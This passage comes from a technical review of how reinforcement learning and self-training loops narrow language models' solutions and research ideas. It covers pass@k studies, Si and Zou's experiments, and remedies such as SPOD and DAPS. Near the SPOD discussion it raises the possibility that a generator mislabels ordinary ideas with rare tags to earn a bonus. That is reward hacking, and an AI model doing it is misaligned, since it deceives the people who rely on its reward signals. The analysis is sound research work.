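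The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. In a run that the researchers tracked step by step, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

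Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. On AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, the original model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Raising the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 helped only slightly, and a penalty for moving away from the original model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

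By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions scored higher than its original version at every *k*. Those solutions acted as reference data and widened the range of problems the model could solve.

Yue and colleagues' stronger claim, that the original model sets an upper limit, has not held up in general. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of tasks on which a 4-billion-parameter model found no complete solution in 128 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model past its original limits. These results depend on someone designing a training plan that leads the model towards problems it can't yet solve.

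The evidence for a loss at large *k* has also needed correction. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that the estimates at neighbouring values of *k* come from the same answers, so two curves may cross because of chance differences on a few problems. If a model solves a problem once in 128 attempts, its estimated pass@64 on that problem is 50%, but without that one success the estimate would be zero.

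Yang required statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at some small *k* and behind at some larger *k* on the same problems. Of nine public models tested at common length limits, only one met this standard, narrowly, and none did after correction for the number of tests. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence, and the curves for all four had crossed on the chart.

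The length limit also mattered. Original models tend to write longer solutions, and unfinished solutions count as wrong. One original model reached an 8,000-token limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the trained version, and the curves did not cross. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the figures were 5.6% and 0.4%, and Yang found a statistically supported crossover on the same problems.

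Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit. The table gives the difference in points between each trained model and its original version.

| Trained model | Difference at pass@1 | Difference at pass@128 | Supported loss at large *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
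| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The losses for the two smaller models are real but small compared with the gains at pass@1. ProRL lost some reach on competition problems, but according to *RL Grokking Recipe*, its developers reported that it had learned to solve kinds of puzzles on which the original model did poorly.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a newer run with Qwen3-14B in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper treats this as proof that reinforcement learning narrows a model, but by Yang's standard a single pair of estimates would need a joint statistical test before it counted as proof.

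### Problems that become locked

Yang also examined which problems caused the losses. ProRL's original model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On average, training improved results on the hard problems. The loss came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the original model could solve but the trained model could not.

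On these locked problems, the trained model kept returning the same wrong answer, often the one the original model had given most frequently. More than 99% of the attempts finished normally, so length limits did not cause the errors. When Yang gave the trained model up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the original model, it still failed on most of the locked problems.

This resembles the concentration that Song and colleagues proposed, except that here the reward came from true answers. A correct checker never rewards the repeated wrong answer, but it may have no right answer to reward. Under the GRPO method described earlier, if every answer in a group is wrong, they all earn the same reward and none receives a training signal. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers will contain no right answer. Training on other problems still changes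 the model, and it can reinforce a tempting wrong answer on a problem the model rarely solves.

The training method may affect whether this loss appears. Yang trained one small model with four versions of GRPO and measured them with up to 4,096 attempts on each of 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the original model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. Song and colleagues, who found no loss with true labels, also used fine-tuning. These results don't establish that fine-tuning is safe in a loop, because its effect depends on where the solutions come from, and pass@*k* can miss a loss of methods on problems that the model still solves.

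### Provers that write their own theorems

Some theorem provers also generate the statements they try to prove, using a component called the conjecturer. A proof checker accepts trivial theorems and treats two statements that differ only in one constant as separate theorems, so this loop of generating and proving statements could fill up with trivial results and near-copies.

In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid trivial conjectures by training the conjecturer to write statements that were provable but hard for the current prover. Their system started from only the axioms of an area such as arithmetic or group theory, and the conjecturer could produce only well-formed statements. The conjectures became harder over successive rounds, measured by how unlikely the initial prover was to prove them. The prover also got better at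 proving theorems written by people.

Dong and Ma (2025) used a similar rule with a larger language model in *STP*. They trained the conjecturer on statements that the prover proved in only a small share of its attempts. Statements it proved nearly every time were too easy, and those it never proved might have been false. To keep the conjecturer from settling on a few topics, they gave more weight to conjectures close to human-written statements that the prover had not yet proved. The system proved about twice as large a share of the formal problems in LeanWorkbook as the best earlier method.

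A difficulty rule works against the usual feedback, in which success leads to more of the same. Once the prover masters a type of statement, that type becomes too easy to earn the conjecturer a reward. But difficulty is a poor guide to value, since joining three unrelated lemmas into one statement makes it harder to prove but not more valuable. The preference for statements close to human ones helps with relevance but ties the conjecturer to subjects people have already written about. Proof rates on human benchmarks measure the prover's skill, and they can rise even if the conjectures cover a narrow range.

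A reliable checker therefore keeps incorrect answers out of the training data, and under fine-tuning it can also preserve the range of problems that a model can solve. In all these experiments, however, people, not the checker, chose which problems the model should attempt, either by supplying a list or by writing the rule that determined which new ones counted.

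## Training experiments on research ideas

Three groups have trained a generator on research ideas rather than on problems set by people. Two of them rewarded the generator for its own proposals over many rounds, which is the reinforcement learning form of the self-training loop. Both measured variety and found that it fell. The third group trained its generator on ideas from other models and did not measure variety.

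### Rewarding ideas for their measured results

In the most direct test, Si and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on the measured results of its own ideas. One task was the nanoGPT speedrun. The other was to improve GRPO itself for teaching competition mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored by that model's accuracy on validation problems. Unmodified GRPO scored 48.0%.

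Each epoch of training was one round of the loop. The generator received a single fixed request containing the baseline code and answered it 128 times for the speedrun or 256 times for the mathematics task. Software turned each answer into code and ran it, and ideas whose code failed scored zero. A speedrun round used 1,024 GPUs, eight for each idea. If every idea had trained for the full 25 minutes, the 68 epochs would have taken about 29,000 GPU-hours, which probably helps explain why such experiments are rare.

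The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 epochs on the speedrun, and from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 epochs on the mathematics task. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend. Si and colleagues consider the best idea more important, because one research breakthrough is worth more than many safe ideas with a good average.

Both averages stayed below the reward the unmodified baseline would have earned (0.307 on the speedrun and 0.480 on the mathematics task) because failures counted as zero. If every speedrun idea that ran had only matched the baseline, the average rewards would mean that 63% of ideas ran at the start and 80% at the end. The whole gain could therefore have come from fewer failures, with no improvement in the ideas that ran.

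The range of ideas shrank at the same time. Si and colleagues read the speedrun proposals and noticed that two ideas kept recurring. One replaced RMSNorm, a layer that keeps the network's internal signals at a steady size, with a similar layer called LayerNorm. The other was an exponential moving average of the model's weights. These two ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at epoch 0 and 119 at epoch 68.

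That left nine proposals for everything else, down from 77. If one in 500 of those other ideas were a breakthrough, the chance of a batch containing one would have fallen from 14% in the first to 1.8% in the last. A generator that narrows this much can't easily raise its best score, even if its average keeps improving.

The ratio of the two favourites to all other ideas grew about 20-fold overall, but only by roughly 4.5% a round. Under the selection formula, a filter that accepted just over 52% of the favourites and 50% of everything else would produce the same growth.

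Si and colleagues chose which two ideas to count after seeing the generator settle on them. Choosing them this way would exaggerate a small shift, but it can't explain a rise from 40% to 93%. They didn't report a count like this for the mathematics task.

### Why simple ideas won

Si and colleagues suggest that the generator learns to propose ideas that are easy to implement because complex ideas fail to run more often. The reward strongly favours easy ideas, since a crash lowers it far more than even the best recipe raises it.

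Their evidence comes from the reasoning that the generator wrote before each idea, which became much shorter during training while the ideas stayed about the same length. Over the first 20 epochs, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning consistently ran less often than the 30% with the shortest. They hypothesize that longer reasoning goes with more complex ideas, but they did not measure complexity directly.

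A side experiment on the mathematics task fits the hypothesis. With a bonus for longer output, the reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose. This run was stopped early, so it is weak evidence.

Ambitious ideas may have disadvantages besides crashes. In a separate search experiment, Si and colleagues sorted three stronger models' ideas into tuning (changes to existing settings) and algorithm changes (anything that needs new code). The table gives the speedrun results as validation loss, so lower is better.

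| Model | Tuning, average | Tuning, best | Algorithm changes, average | Algorithm changes, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

Tuning had a better average than algorithm changes for all three models, but the best single idea was an algorithm change for two of them, and the two types tied for the third. A crashed run produces no loss, so these averages presumably cover only ideas that ran. Training that rewards the average result would therefore favour tuning even with a perfect coding agent. The results were less consistent on the mathematics task, where algorithm changes had the better average for Claude 4.5 Opus.

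### How much the setup contributed

Some of the narrowing probably comes from how Si and colleagues set up the experiment. They used one request per task, and reinforcement learning on a single question is supposed to settle on the best answer it can find. The request did not list earlier proposals and the reward did not penalise repetition, so the hundredth copy of the moving-average idea received the same reward as the first. The moving average was a good idea, and the best recipe from their search included it, but in a real research programme a second copy would be nearly worthless.

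The coding agent also failed to implement some ideas. In the search experiment, Claude 4.5 Opus proposed a version of GRPO that limits changes to the model more tightly for early words in an answer than for later ones. It ran and reached 59.8% accuracy. A follow-up extended the idea with a second limit based on how much the rewards in each group varied, but its code failed. Under the reinforcement learning reward, the first idea would have earned 0.598 and the follow-up 0. Si and colleagues say that most failures involved complicated changes or software packages that the test environment lacked. A better coding agent would remove part of the penalty on complex ideas, but the difference in averages between tuning and algorithm changes would remain.

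Before any training, two ideas already made up 40% of the generator's proposals. Si and colleagues list this lack of variety as one possible cause of the collapse, along with a training objective that doesn't reward exploration. They report one main run per task with one model, so the speed of the collapse may differ for other generators.

### Reusing winners without retraining

Si and colleagues kept the accepted ideas from their search in the prompt and did not change the model's weights. They ran the search for ten epochs using each of the three models in the table, with 80 ideas per epoch on the speedrun and 50 on the mathematics task.

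Reusing winning ideas helped at first. With GPT-5 on the speedrun, Si and colleagues compared the first three epochs of the search with sampling the same number of ideas and keeping the best. The two methods performed about equally in the first epoch, and the search was clearly ahead after that.

After that, only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving, and it found its best speedrun recipe at epoch 9. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 stopped improving early. On the mathematics task, Sonnet reached 69.4% at epoch 2 by tuning the simpler algorithm it had found, and nothing it proposed later did better. The best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem scored 68.8%, so Sonnet may have been close to the limit of the task. It was not at the limit on the speedrun, where its best loss was 3.208 and Opus reached 3.141.

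Si and colleagues did not track how the mix of ideas changed from epoch to epoch, so the early plateau in the best score could mean that the winning ideas in the prompt had narrowed what the model proposed, or that the model was still proposing varied ideas but had run out of good ones. On the mathematics task, 41.1% of Sonnet's ideas were tuning, compared with 3.7% of Opus's and 5.0% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 still reached a plateau, so a shift toward tuning can't be the general cause.

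Comparing the study's search and reinforcement learning runs also doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights. The search used stronger models and at most 800 ideas per run, while the reinforcement learning run used a weaker model and about 8,700 ideas. The search also included requests for completely different ideas in part of each batch. Any of these differences could explain why the search found better recipes.

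### Varied wording and fewer methods

Zou and colleagues, at Alibaba and Wuhan University, trained on many different requests and sorted each idea into a method family. For the speedrun, they first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 79 past changes from the contest, then trained it with GRPO for 50 steps on the verifier's scores. They tested it on 28 held-out requests, each describing the state of the code and some earlier changes, and had it generate eight ideas per request.

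They did the same for a commercial recommender system and the compiler for the Rust programming language. The recommender experiment used about 55,000 training examples from internal code repositories and an 8-billion-parameter generator. In the Rust experiment, the task was to propose a change that makes compiling faster. The table compares each generator before and after reinforcement learning. A hit means that at least one of the eight ideas belonged to a family that turned out to be right for that request.

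| Measure | Speedrun | Recommender system | Rust compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-family share before | 41.5% | 42.0% | 23.3% |
| Top-family share after | 62.1% | 50.0% | 26.2% |
| Families per eight ideas before | 3.68 | 3.05 | 4.62 |
| Families per eight ideas after | 3.00 | 2.54 | 4.42 |
| Requests with a hit before | 78.3% | 96.0% | 80.3% |
| Requests with a hit after | 69.6% | 94.9% | 80.9% |

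All three generators narrowed, but by very different amounts. The Rust generator barely narrowed, as its top-family share rose by 3 percentage points and its hit rate by one request out of 157. The speedrun generator's top-family share rose by 21 points, and the result held across five repeats, which ended between 57% and 64%. The speedrun case also had the smallest model and by far the least training data, with 79 examples against 1,414 for Rust. A small, repetitive training set may make narrowing worse, but the three cases differ in too many ways to be sure. Zou and colleagues did rule out one simple cause, since rebalancing the speedrun training data across families left the concentration largely unchanged.

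Measures of wording changed little on the speedrun after GRPO. The average distance between ideas, based on the words they used, fell by 4.6%, and other surface statistics fell by 2% to 8%. Measures based on families of ideas changed by 18% to 29%. The 29% is the growth of the largest family in each batch of eight, from an average of 3.9 ideas to 5.1. When ideas from all the requests were pooled, the top family's share grew by half.

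Zou and colleagues conclude that wording stays diverse while methods collapse. Their figures show this, but the percentages are not directly comparable. In the earlier example of eight ideas, moving from an even split to a 5-1-1-1 split cut breadth by 3% and the effective number of families by 43%. A fall of a few percent in a wording measure might therefore reflect a large concentration of methods, which a developer who watched only the wording would probably miss.

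For example, one request involved code at an early stage, and the contributor's next change added standard weight decay, a basic optimizer technique, which cut training time by more than four minutes. Before reinforcement learning, one of the generator's eight ideas for this request was an optimizer change. Afterwards, five of the eight were about attention, two about architecture and one about system code, so no ranking of them could have selected an optimizer change.

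### The cost of a favourite family

Zou and colleagues found that the narrower generator scored higher on the ten test requests from the same contest track as the training data, both in the average verifier score and in the best of the eight scores. On the 18 requests from a second track, which trains a larger model, the average fell slightly and the best score hardly changed. Training used the same verifier, so part of the gain on the first track may come from the generator learning to produce ideas that this verifier scores highly.

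In the recommender data, reinforcement learning caused a more serious problem by pushing the generator further towards changes to the loss formula, which were already the most common family of ideas in the company's history. The largest recorded gains were concentrated in less common families, such as optimization and training infrastructure.

Zou and colleagues also estimated how much concentration would slow progress over time. In each of 30 simulated rounds, they drew a family at random, weighted by the trained generator's preferences, and awarded the next unused gain from that family's recorded speedrun improvements. The generator trained with GRPO spent about nine of the 30 rounds on families with no gains left. The simulation assumes that each family has a fixed list of improvements, so its design makes a concentrated generator run out of gains. Real families can yield new ideas, although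 the recorded gains suggest that no family does so forever.

The generator was still useful in practice despite narrowing. In the recommender system, engineers' tools implemented and tested its ideas. Its top-ranked idea reduced the loss for 68% of requests, compared with 32% for human experts and 31% for GPT-5.5. This version did not include SPOD, the group's remedy for narrowing. It then drove 20 consecutive improvements to the live system in two weeks, and the rate at which the system's top 200 suggestions included what users wanted rose by 23.6%. Those rounds changed the recommender, but Zou and colleagues do not describe retraining the generator between them. The results therefore show that a narrowed generator can keep finding gains for 20 rounds, but not what would happen if each round also retrained the generator.

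### Why a better verifier narrowed the generator more

On the speedrun, Zou and colleagues found that variety fell more when the filter was more accurate, although one might expect such a filter to reject fewer good ideas from unusual families. They added different amounts of random noise to one verifier's scores, producing verifier fidelities of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.83, and trained a generator against each. The top-family share rose from 41.5% before reinforcement learning to 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5%, respectively.

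This design changes the strength of the training signal as much as its accuracy. Noise unrelated to an idea's family cancels out over many ideas, but it makes each update less informative. Suppose half of a large group of ideas comes from a family that scores one point higher than the other half. Without noise, the training signal *A* in GRPO is +1 for the better family and −1 for the other, a gap of 2. Noise with a standard deviation of one point shrinks the average gap to about 0.9. Training with the noisy verifier therefore produces the same preference more slowly, which agrees with the mathematical result that errors unrelated to the true reward only delay convergence.

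All three conditions used the same underlying scores, including any family preferences they contained, so the experiment did not test whether a verifier that judged neglected families more fairly would also speed up concentration. It is good evidence that cleaner scores do so, but weak evidence that every kind of improvement in a verifier would.

Song and colleagues seem to contradict even the narrower claim. On mathematics problems, their model kept its range of solutions only when they filtered with true labels, the most accurate filter they tried.

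### Yes/no verdicts and graded scores

One possible explanation is that the true labels in mathematics were yes/no verdicts, while the speedrun verifier gave graded scores. As described earlier in the mathematics of selection, correct answers can tie for the top score, but selection on graded scores keeps favouring the highest-scoring idea.

Under GRPO, rewarding any idea that helps has a very different effect from rewarding the size of the saving. In a group of eight ideas that all speed up training, four might be attention changes that save 3% each and four might be optimizer changes that save 2% each. If the reward depends only on whether an idea helps, all eight get the same reward, so none gets a training signal. If the reward is the saving itself, the average is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each attention idea gets a signal of +1 and each optimizer idea gets −1. Savings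 of 3% and 2.9% would produce the same signals, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

This is an inference from separate studies, none of which tested it directly. Song and colleagues fine-tuned on accepted answers and measured pass@*k*, while Zou and colleagues used reinforcement learning and counted method families. Both results could hold for the same generator, because pass@*k* does not count methods.

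Grading alone doesn't determine how much a generator narrows. The Rust, recommender and speedrun generators all trained on graded scores, but their top-family shares rose by 3, 8 and 21 percentage points. Yes/no rewards don't guarantee variety either. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that models concentrated on a few of many equally rewarded answers, and Yue and colleagues found losses at large *k* even with a checker that had the right answer.

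The speedrun experiment by Si and colleagues is the hardest case for a simple version of the explanation. Their reward was graded, but a working recipe scored so much higher than a crash that the reward behaved almost like a yes/no test of whether the code ran. The generator still narrowed drastically. Simple ideas passed that test more often than complex ones, so the families of ideas never earned equal rewards.

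Variety should survive when every acceptable idea reliably earns the same reward, whatever its family. Correct proofs meet this condition. Research ideas usually don't, because their results differ in size and the chance of a working experiment depends on the kind of idea. A proper test would train two copies of one generator on the same ideas with the same algorithm, giving one copy the verifier's scores and the other only a pass or fail based on those scores. It would then count the families among each copy's accepted ideas.

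### One pass over other models' ideas

The third group's work shows what the first step of a loop can achieve, though the group did not build a full one. In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (2026), Lu, Konan and Liu turned 1,000 machine learning papers into tasks for AI systems. AI agents reproduced each paper's method and wrote rules for scoring new methods against it. A score of 0 means a new method performs as well as the paper's, and 100 means it improves on the paper's by as much as a reference group of leading models typically does.

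They then trained Qwen3-8B to propose ideas, first on 1,000 examples of the reasoning and final ideas from other systems' earlier attempts. Next, they trained it with a version of GRPO in a single pass over 1,500 ideas that already had measured scores. They adjusted the rewards so that each idea was compared only with other ideas for the same task.

To test the result, they took one idea from each stage of training for each of ten papers the model had not seen. The same system, GPT-5.6 Sol, implemented all 30 ideas.

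| Stage of training | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41 | 51 |
| After learning from examples | 84 | 63 |
| After the pass over scored ideas | 106 | 90 |

The results point in an encouraging direction, but they cover only ten papers. The first stage of training doubled the median and raised the mean by only 11 points, which suggests that large changes on a few papers matter a lot. The scores also partly reflect the skill of the system that implemented the ideas, which is among the strongest available. Lu and colleagues instructed it to follow each idea faithfully, but it could still tune the method within that idea.

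Lu and colleagues do not include a measure of variety in their main results or their description of the training and testing. They report that the spread of scores across papers grew with training, but that spread could widen even if every idea used the same method. Comparing one idea per paper at each stage also could not show whether the ideas had become less varied. Measuring variety would require a batch of ideas for each paper, sorted into families, before and after training.

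Even with such a measure, the experiment would provide little evidence about a repeated loop. The 1,500 ideas came from other systems, and the generator's own proposals were never added to its training data. A family that the generator neglected could still appear in the training set because another model had proposed it. The set was fixed, so a preference the generator picked up early in the pass could not change which ideas it trained on later. One round of selection also has little effect by itself, as in the earlier example of three families.

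Lu and colleagues also limited how far each update could move the generator from its state after the first stage, because an earlier version of the training had collapsed. Collapse here means that the model's probabilities became unstable when training lowered the probability of the text of low-scoring ideas without limit. This failure of the training method is a different problem from a loss of research directions.

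To turn this setup into a self-training loop, a developer would need to generate new ideas for the training tasks with the trained generator, implement and score them, and train on the results. The recorded attempts took 5.4 hours each on average, so replacing the 1,500 scored ideas would take about 8,100 hours of running time per round, which could be split across machines.

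## Tests of methods for keeping ideas varied

A developer can try to keep a generator's ideas varied by changing the reward, the prompt, the search that chooses which ideas to run, or the training data. Researchers have tested methods of each kind, and several of the methods increased measured variety. Few of these tests trained a generator on research ideas, and none ran the full loop with new experimental results in every round.

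### Correcting rewards by method family

Zou and colleagues designed a remedy for the narrowing they had found, in which reinforcement learning pushed a generator towards a few method families. They call it Semantic Prior Optimization and Debiasing (SPOD). It changes the rewards that GRPO uses, in three steps:

1. Each idea gets a tag that names its method family.
2. Ideas from families that usually score high lose some reward, and ideas from families that usually score low gain some.
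3. The best idea from each family in a group keeps its original reward.

Step 2 subtracts *β* × *s* × *φ*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and *β*, which is 1 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the correction. To find *φ*, Zou and colleagues take each family's average reward on a fixed set of labelled ideas and count how many standard deviations it lies above or below the mean of all the family averages.

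Suppose there are only two families, and attention changes average 3 on the fixed set while optimizer changes average 2. Then *φ* is +1 for attention changes and −1 for optimizer changes. In a group of four ideas with the rewards below, *s* is 0.56.

| Idea | Original reward | Training signal under GRPO | Corrected reward | Training signal under SPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attention change | 3.2 | +1.25 | 3.20 | +1.73 |
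| Second attention change | 2.8 | +0.53 | 2.24 | −0.65 |
| Best optimizer change | 2.3 | −0.36 | 2.30 | −0.49 |
| Second optimizer change | 1.7 | −1.43 | 2.26 | −0.59 |

Ordinary GRPO reinforces both attention ideas, while SPOD reinforces only the better one. Attention remains the leading family, but its total signal falls from +1.78 to +1.08. As an odd side effect, the exemption in step 3 withholds the bonus from the best idea in low-scoring families. The second optimizer idea would have overtaken the best one if it had trailed by less than 0.56.

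Zou and colleagues prove that, if *s* is held fixed, step 2 alone leaves competition within a family unchanged and multiplies the gap between families by 1 − *βs*/*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the family averages. They say this factor lies between 0 and 1 at standard settings, but that requires the rewards in a group to vary less than the family averages, which may not be the case. In the example, *σ* is 0.5 and the factor is −0.12, so without the exemption the correction would have put optimizer changes slightly ahead.

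### What SPOD achieved

On the nanoGPT speedrun, the top-family share was 41.5% before reinforcement learning, 62.1% after ordinary GRPO and 33.5% after training with SPOD. SPOD therefore left the generator slightly more varied than it was before training. When Zou and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the share averaged 35.5% with SPOD and 60.8% with GRPO. SPOD also found a correct family for 21 of the 23 test requests with known answers, compared with 16 for GRPO and 18 before reinforcement learning.

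Finding the correct family is an easy test to pass. For the weight-decay request described earlier, SPOD's top idea proposed larger steps, larger batches and a shorter warm-up. It counted as a success because both the request and the idea were optimizer changes.

Most of the improvement came from correcting the rewards. Tags alone left the top-family share at 64.3%, the correction lowered it to 38.8%, and the exemption lowered it further to 33.5%. SPOD also finished below the starting share in the other two domains, where GRPO had narrowed the generator less. The share fell from 42.0% to 34.1% on the recommender system and from 23.3% to 20.1% on the Rust compiler. But the Rust generator's eight ideas covered slightly fewer families after reinforcement learning, 4.54 compared with 4.62 before.

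SPOD's practical gains were smaller. When engineers' tools implemented and tested the recommender ideas, at least one of the top three reduced the loss for 83% of requests with SPOD and 79% without it. The top idea alone reduced the loss for 69% of requests with SPOD and 68% without it.

The larger difference comes from the simulation described earlier, which favours an even spread by design. After 30 rounds, the SPOD generator had a cumulative gain of 246.5, compared with 197.2 for the GRPO generator. Neither generator retrained during those rounds.

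SPOD requires a list of families and a set of labelled, scored ideas, but no extra experiments. When Zou and colleagues gave 60% of the ideas a wrong label, SPOD still beat GRPO on all eight of their measures. It worked almost as well with two families as with five, but the benefit disappeared with 184.

SPOD's protection still depends on the choice of families. It doesn't protect an approach that fits none of the five, or stop a generator from proposing the same optimizer change every time it proposes one. A generator could also, in principle, earn the bonus by putting a rare tag on an ordinary idea, because Zou and colleagues instructed it to begin each idea with its category. In the earlier comparison of labelling methods, the gap between generators trained with SPOD and GRPO was smaller when simpler classifiers assigned the labels. Misused tags could explain this, but cruder labels would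 shrink the gap anyway, so the result neither shows nor rules out misuse.

The evidence comes from one group, which tested small models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. No other group appears to have repeated the experiments.

### Entropy bonuses and rewards for groups

Reinforcement learning usually encourages exploration with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for being uncertain about the next word. On the speedrun, the top-family share with this bonus was 64.3%, slightly worse than with GRPO alone. Zou and colleagues tried four other methods that also act on individual words or on the size of each update. The best, which gives a stronger training signal where the model is uncertain, lowered the share to 52.2%. The other three had shares between 60.3% and 64.3%.

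A model can be unsure how to phrase an idea and still be nearly certain to propose a change to attention. SPOD training had the opposite effect, making wording more predictable but methods more varied. Next-word entropy fell by 19.1% during training with SPOD and by 8.4% with GRPO, while the entropy of method families rose by 6.4% with SPOD and fell by 24.3% with GRPO.

The recommender system was a partial exception, because the entropy bonus kept the top-family share at 42.8%, close to where it began. But the share of requests with a correct family among the eight ideas fell to 86.0%, compared with 94.9% for GRPO.

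Other recent rewards depend on how an answer relates to other answers. Some come from self-play, in which a model writes questions that it or another model then learns to solve. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2026, one that penalises a question for resembling those in a memory and another that rewards covering more clusters of meaning. *Sample What You Say* (2026) uses rewards that depend on the whole GRPO group to make a model's repeated answers follow a stated distribution. To use this for research, a developer would have to decide in advance what share each research direction should get.

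### Requesting several options at once

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than changing the model. In verbalized sampling, a user asks for several answers in one call, each with the model's estimate of its probability. The prompt in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) calls for samples from the model's full range of answers, while the prompt in *Creative Priming* (2026) calls for unlikely ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the technique as a way to collect more varied data for reinforcement learning, with software picking one answer at random, weighted by the stated probabilities.

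*Sample What You Say* reports that models trained to follow instructions tend to give the same answer when a user requests one random draw, but can correctly describe the target distribution in a single call. The method relies on this difference.

The extra variety can reduce quality. In *Creative Priming*, the average judge score for GPT-5-nano fell from 90.6 with ordinary requests to 83.2 with verbalized sampling, and the score for GPT-5.4 fell from 89.7 to 85.2. The paper's own method, in which a second model first writes prompts meant to move the answer away from the usual, gave less variety but scored above ordinary requests on all four models tested. Combining the two methods gave the best results on every combined measure of creativity.

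Asking a model for all the answers to a question may work as well as verbalized sampling, which also asks for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two methods on questions that have many answers. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

Two other approaches resemble choosing a method family before writing the idea. *Gacha Decoding* describes having the model sample a short plan at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, and then write the answer at the normal temperature. Carichon and colleagues tested 25 prompts, some of which tell the model to list ideas, sort them into categories and then propose ideas outside those categories.

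A more invasive method restores some of the model's layers to their state before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) found that this made answers to open-ended questions more varied and combined well with verbalized sampling. In a self-training loop, restoring layers would also erase what they had learned from accepted ideas.

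None of these experiments involved research ideas or retraining. A better prompt changes which ideas reach the filter but not the rate at which the filter accepts ideas from each family. Selection would therefore continue, although rare families would have more chances to pass in each round.

### Matching directions to researchers

Another way to vary ideas is to give different people different directions. In a pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku the biography and publication titles of each of 24 researchers in three areas of AI, and asked for one research direction per person. Only two pairs of directions were near-duplicates, both about measuring uncertainty in clinical image analysis, though the sample was small.

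The pilot also tested whether directions could be swapped between researchers. A model scored how well each direction fitted a researcher by averaging three ratings: whether the person could carry it out, whether they could judge the relevant literature, and whether it would stretch them. The average score was 0.765 for the intended researcher and 0.594 for the others. The difference came entirely from the first two ratings, since other people's directions would stretch a researcher just as much.

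The full system, DivAlign, therefore chooses only among directions written for each person. A model builds a detailed profile from up to 15 papers, proposes five directions, and scores their fit. Software then assigns one direction at a time. It picks the researcher and direction with the highest value of

fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest direction already assigned.

A direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.75 scores 0.65, so it ranks below one with a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.45, which scores 0.67.

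Xu and colleagues tested DivAlign on 95 AI researchers. The average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.704 with the pilot's simple request, 0.663 when each person received their best-fitting direction, and 0.608 with the penalty. The penalty lowered average fit only from 0.774 to 0.773.

The simple request already scored 0.752 for fit, or 97% of the best score, so the claim that DivAlign keeps 99.9% of the fit is less impressive than it sounds. A model judged the fit from a few years of each person's papers, and nobody tried to carry out the directions. However, sixteen researchers compared sets of five directions without knowing their source, and they preferred DivAlign's more often for breadth, distinctness and quality.

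Covering all 95 people took 285 model calls. Using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write the directions made the best-fitting ones slightly more alike, raising their nearest-neighbour similarity from 0.663 to 0.689. The penalty removed most of that increase.

### Changing which ideas the search runs

A search can also favour variety when it chooses what to test. He and colleagues studied automated research loops in which a model edits a training program, runs it, and keeps the edit if a score improves. The editing model's weights never change. They ran the loops for 500 steps on four tasks, including pretraining a small language model and improving a prompt. The edits kept changing different lines of code, but the number of active clusters of meaning among them fell by 50% to 70%. By step 300, the gains measured inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times those on separate tests.

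Their remedy, Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling (DAPS), has three parts. First, the model proposes several edits for each step, and software picks one at random, giving extra weight to rare types. At the simplest setting, the weight is 1 divided by the type's share of recent accepted edits, so a type with a 50% share gets a weight of 2 and one with a 5% share gets 20. Second, the software rejects any edit whose description is too similar to that of one of the last 200 accepted edits. Third, every ten steps, the software compares progress on the loop's score with progress on a separate test. If the gap is too wide, it restores an earlier version of the program and tells the model it has done so.

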